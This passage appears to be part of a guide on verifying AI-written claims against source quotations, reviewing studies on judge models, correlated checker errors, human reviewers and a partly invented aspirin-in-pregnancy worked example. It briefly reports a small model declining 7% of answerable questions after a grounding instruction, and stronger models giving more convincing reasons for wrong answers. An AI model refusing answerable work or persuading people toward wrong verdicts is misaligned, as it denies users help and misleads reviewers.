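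| How the claim went beyond its quotation | Claude Opus 5 | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| Added a point the quotation does not mention | 347 | 2,725 |
| Made a recommendation stronger or a finding more certain | 40 | 293 |
| Widened the population | 9 | 115 |
| Turned an association into a cause | 5 | 12 |

Most of the added points had support in the sections the writer model had been given, but the model had quoted too little of it. For the last column of the first table, DeepSeek searched those sections for the missing support, and a program confirmed that each passage it returned appeared there. The search found support for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 partly supported claims, which raised that model's total from 37.1% to 85.1%. The paper reports no human check of these results, so the 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%.

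Two of the researchers checked DeepSeek's verdicts on support by labelling 70 claims without seeing those verdicts. Both accepted all 30 claims that DeepSeek had passed. Of the 30 it had called partly supported, one researcher accepted four as fully supported and the other accepted five. In every disagreement, DeepSeek was stricter than the researcher. If it was equally strict with Claude Opus 5, Claude's true figure would be about 45% to 47%, still far below GPT-5.4's. The gap between those two models also remained when GPT-5 mini or Grok 4.3 was the judge.

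The instructions caused part of the problem because they asked for a "short" passage. Asking instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim raised Claude Opus 5's score to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%. Claude had scored between 37.1% and 43.4% in three runs with the original wording, so its real gain is probably nearer 13 points than 17. Long sentences also made full support less likely. Over half of Claude's quoted claims had 35 words or more, and only 28.1% of these had full support, compared with 59.3% of those under 25 words. A better instruction would therefore ask for short claims and complete quotations.

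An exact quotation can still mislead if it stops too soon. In the earlier Zelorin example, patients may stop the drug suddenly *only if* they have taken it for less than a week. A writer model could quote "Patients may stop Zelorin suddenly", which matches the source exactly, and a checker that saw only those words would accept the claim. An ellipsis can hide a condition in the same way. It is safer to require whole sentences and give the checker the surrounding paragraph.

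### A written rule on qualifiers

A checker also needs a rule for which changes of wording matter. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) includes one in its instructions for a judge model. Dropping a qualifier counts as a new claim, as does turning "may" into "will" or "most" into "all". A paraphrase that keeps the meaning doesn't count, and neither does advice, unless the advice states a fact. A hedge doesn't excuse an unsupported statement, so "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" is still a claim about X.

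The study gave two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. With no instruction to keep to the material, they made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the parts it left out. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and to say when it didn't cover something cut these rates to 0% and 6%. A small drawback was that Llama then declined to answer 7% of the parts that the material did cover.

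Most of the remaining problems were overstatements. For example, one answer gave an English test score of 6.5 as "the score needed", when the material gave it as the requirement for most programmes. Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge, found an added or strengthened claim in 2% of its own answers to the covered parts and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same rule, found 17% and 19%, which suggests that a checker may not apply a rule it has been given.

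People found it hard to apply too. Mohammadi labelled 30 parts of answers by hand without seeing the verdicts, and agreed with Haiku on 20 and with Sonnet on 22. When he reread the ten disagreements with Haiku, he decided that Haiku had missed three strengthened answers and that he had wrongly flagged three fair paraphrases. Haiku's reading was better in two more cases, and the last two were borderline.

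The study can't show how much the rule helps. Mohammadi and the judge agreed on 18 of 30 parts in a check before he wrote the rule, but that check used different answers and an older version of the dataset. The best evidence for such a rule is indirect. On ForceBench, described earlier, asking about a claim's *strength* nearly halved the failure rate, and a longer list of error types added nothing. A short rule with one example of a change to reject and one of a change to accept is probably enough.

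### A record of claims and quotations

For a text that someone will revise or publish, it helps to keep a list of its claims, each with its source, the location in the source and the exact quotation. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) describes such a list for a set of published criteria that drew on five outside sources. Software blocked publication until every claim with a number in it had a matching quotation.

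Five of the 15 claims in the first draft failed. The source contradicted one, and the other four were broader than the evidence. Two versions of the text gave the same figure but attributed it to different groups in an experiment, and nobody noticed until a program compared each version with the source. Of the 26 claims in the final record, 25 had a quotation and one was labelled as the author's own arithmetic.

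This example covers one author checking one document, and with 15 claims the underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Gozel is also founding a company that assesses automated evaluators. The example is still useful because the conditions were good. The author had read the sources, wrote carefully and had no deadline.

With a record, software can confirm that a quotation exists and that a number matches, but a person or a checker must still decide whether the claim is broader than the quotation. The record also covers only the claims that someone has entered. If it leaves out claims without numbers, a sentence such as "Researchers agree that Zelorin reduces anxiety" will never be checked.

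### Checkers with different weaknesses

Adding a second checker helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one short text entailed another, on items that 100 people had each labelled. A standard formula converts the overlap in their errors into a number of independent votes:

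independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On the main dataset, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the votes of nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). Three models would be equivalent to 1.7, and any number of models with the same error correlation could be equivalent to no more than 2.6. The majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

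Even when all nine models agreed, their answer was wrong about one time in eleven. Some of those errors may be sensible readings that most of the human labellers did not share, since a third of the items were the ones people had disagreed about most. But an editor who never looks at unanimous verdicts would miss any real errors among them. The risk that models agree on a wrong answer is greater when they haven't read the source. *JuryProbe* (2026) studies panels of such models and checks the riskier claims they accept against evidence.

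A better combination uses different kinds of check. One program can match quotations, and another can trace numbers by comparing each value with nearby decoys, like the one described earlier. A trained checker and a general model can then assess the meaning. GauntletScore partly follows this approach by combining decision models with a general model.

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) suggests two tests before adding a checker. The new checker should agree with human labels on your own material clearly more often than chance, and when it disagrees with the existing checker, each should sometimes be right. The study was about database queries, but the same reasoning applies to documents. GPT-5.4 mini and a weaker model disagreed on 154 cases, and GPT-5.4 mini was right in 142, so using the weaker model's verdicts would have done harm.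 A Qwen model disagreed with GPT-5.4 mini on only 19 cases, which split 12 to 7.

The researchers used three competent models, accepted their verdicts when they were unanimous, and sent the remaining 10.3% of cases to a person. Agreement between the automatic verdicts and human labels rose from a kappa of 0.731 to 0.788 because the hard cases had been removed, not because the models had become better at judging.

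Finding out why checkers disagree is useful before paying people to settle the disagreements. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), disagreements among three leading models reflected consistent differences in strictness. If one checker rejects more claims than another, a reviewer will spend much of the time repeatedly deciding the same question about small differences in wording. A clearer rule would settle many of those cases at once.

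### People miss errors too

Human readers catch some errors that models miss, but they overlook many themselves. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions, and GPT-5 searched the same answers. Medical experts then reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the first readers had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

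The experts found errors in 703 of the 834 sections. GPT-5 had flagged 530 of these and missed 173. The first readers had flagged about 17% of them on average, but the comparison is unfair to the readers because 389 of the 834 sections were included only because GPT-5 had raised an objection. The task was also harder than comparing a claim with a passage, because it required judging whether the answers were true.

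Two medical experts who reviewed the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and two professional fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. A record should therefore include a way to mark a claim as disputed, because forcing a verdict would hide a real difference of opinion.

Sending only the doubtful claims to people can work if the checker's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. A model and paid reviewers checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers against the web. The model was right on 87.7% of them, and the reviewers' majority verdict was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the reviewers were right on 71.3% and the model on 60.5%. Using the reviewers' verdicts on those sentences and the model's on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers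 chose the confidence cut-off after seeing which ones worked best, so the gain might be a little smaller in ordinary use.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tried the same approach on a wider mix of questions, including long documents and lies in conversation, and gained only 0.4 points. GPT-5 mini was about as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence could not be used to pick out the questions that needed a person. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice of which questions to give to people could not have gained more than that.

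### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A reviewer who gets a doubtful claim usually also sees the checker's explanation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether such explanations help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. They had 19 students judge a model's answers, half of them wrong, to competition maths problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw only the answer, and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. With roughly 150 judgements in each group, the drop could be chance, but there was no sign that the working helped.

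For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used models as the readers. They averaged the readers' accuracy over right and wrong answers, giving equal weight to answers that were easy and hard to judge without an explanation. By this measure, the most accurate writer models tended to give the least useful explanations, because they gave more convincing reasons for their wrong answers. Neither rewriting the explanations in a clearer style nor adding hedges where the writer model was unsure made a consistent difference.

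New information did help on factual questions. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each statement in the explanation and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models that wrote the explanations were small, so the readers were partly benefiting from a better model's opinion.

Results from trials with human readers are more mixed. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each saw eight claims with AI verdicts that were wrong half the time. Participants could open the evidence with one click, and could either use the verdict or ask for more research.

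| What participants saw besides the verdict | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a certainty score | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations did not significantly change how often people relied on the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but they made people less likely to open all the evidence. That effect might do more damage in daily work than in a short paid trial with a handful of claims.

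Jain and colleagues found that people relied too much on the model, even when they could see the evidence. They gave reviewers different parts of the model's output for the 280 low-confidence sentences. When reviewers saw the evidence together with the model's reasoning and verdicts, they were right on 84% to 86% of the sentences the model had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. But on the sentences the model had misjudged, they did significantly worse than reviewers who had no help. Search results and quotations alone raised accuracy to 79.3% where the model was right and did not lower it where the model was wrong.

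The two trials' different comparison groups help reconcile their results. Everyone in Warren and colleagues' trial saw the AI's verdict, so the trial tested only what an explanation adds. Jain and colleagues compared their reviewers with people who saw nothing from the model, so the verdict itself could have persuaded the reviewers. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they showed people the model's two most likely answers. People did much better when the suggestions were correct but did not improve significantly when the model was wrong.

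The safest order is therefore to show the reviewer the claim and the passages first, ask for a verdict, and only then reveal what the checker decided. With quotations to help them, Jain and colleagues' reviewers reached 84.5% on the low-confidence sentences by majority vote, which brought the combined system to 91.3%. But when the researchers returned to the same pool of reviewers, by then more practiced, quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and seeing the model's full output, including its verdicts and confidence, made reviewers less accurate than working alone.

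### A labelled sample of your own documents

Published error rates vary so much between datasets that anyone who relies on a checker should measure its error rate on their own material. The usual shortcut, counting how many flags are correct, doesn't measure how many errors the checker missed.

Suppose a checker has judged 2,000 claims, passing 1,800 and flagging 200. Someone labels 100 randomly chosen claims from each group without seeing the verdicts, and finds that 45 of the flagged claims and 4 of the passed claims are unsupported. Scaled up to the full groups, these rates suggest 90 correct flags and 72 missed errors. By that estimate, the checker caught 90 of 162 errors, or 56%, and wrongly flagged 110 of 1,838 sound claims, or 6%.

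The 56% estimate is very rough because it depends on just four missed errors. The true number missed could be anywhere from about 20 to 180, which would put the share caught between a third and four-fifths. If accepting an unsupported claim is the more serious mistake, most of the labelling effort should go to claims that passed. Even if we find no errors in n passed claims, the error rate could still be as high as 3/n at about 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 claims.

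Several details affect how far to trust the sample:

- Two people should label at least part of it, since Cecil and Freedman's results suggest that one reader will miss a lot.
- The sample should include claims on which every checker agreed. Labelling only the disagreements leaves shared mistakes undiscovered.
- Results should be separate for each kind of error. Mohammadi found that people and judges easily agreed on whether an answer addressed a question, and often disagreed on whether it had strengthened the source. One overall figure would have hidden this.
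- A change of model or prompt calls for a new test.

Borderline claims from the sample can also go into the prompt as worked examples, which helped most models in tests by Seo and colleagues. The next test then needs new claims. Deleting the supporting passage for a few claims and rerunning the check shows whether the checker is answering from memory.

### One claim from start to finish

One of Claude Opus 5's claims in *Verifiable by Construction* is that a patient should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that involves high blood pressure. The quotation given for it begins "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" and later mentions pre-eclampsia. The claim, the quotation and the first verdict below are real, but the rest of the guideline text and the later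 steps are invented.

1. A program finds the quotation in the cited section, so it passes the first test.
2. The checker compares the claim with the quotation point by point. The counselling, the dose and the purpose all have support, but the quotation doesn't mention 12 weeks. The verdict is "partially supported".
3. The quotation starts in the middle of a sentence, so it doesn't show *who* should be counselled. The program fetches the whole sentence, which turns out to be about pregnant women with long-term high blood pressure. The user's question describes a patient with that condition, so the advice applies to her.
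4. The checker looks at the qualifiers. Both texts recommend counselling, so the strength is the same. "She should take aspirin" would have been an overstatement.
5. A search of the other sections that the model read finds a sentence saying that treatment should start between 12 and 16 weeks. The program confirms the wording and adds it as a second quotation.
6. Two checkers judge the claim again. One accepts "from 12 weeks", and the other objects that the claim has lost the upper limit.
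7. The disagreement goes to a clinician, who reads the claim and both passages before seeing either verdict. She decides that a reader could take the claim to mean that starting at 25 weeks is fine, and she corrects it.

The entry in the record then looks like this:

| | |
|---|---|
| Claim | She should be counselled about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting between 12 and 16 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. |
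| Source | Title and edition of the guideline, with both section numbers |
| Quotations | The two complete sentences |
| Verdict | Supported after correction |
| Correction | Added the upper limit of 16 weeks |
| Decided by | Clinician, after two checkers disagreed |

When a new edition of the guideline comes out, searching the record for the old edition will find this claim, so it can be checked again.
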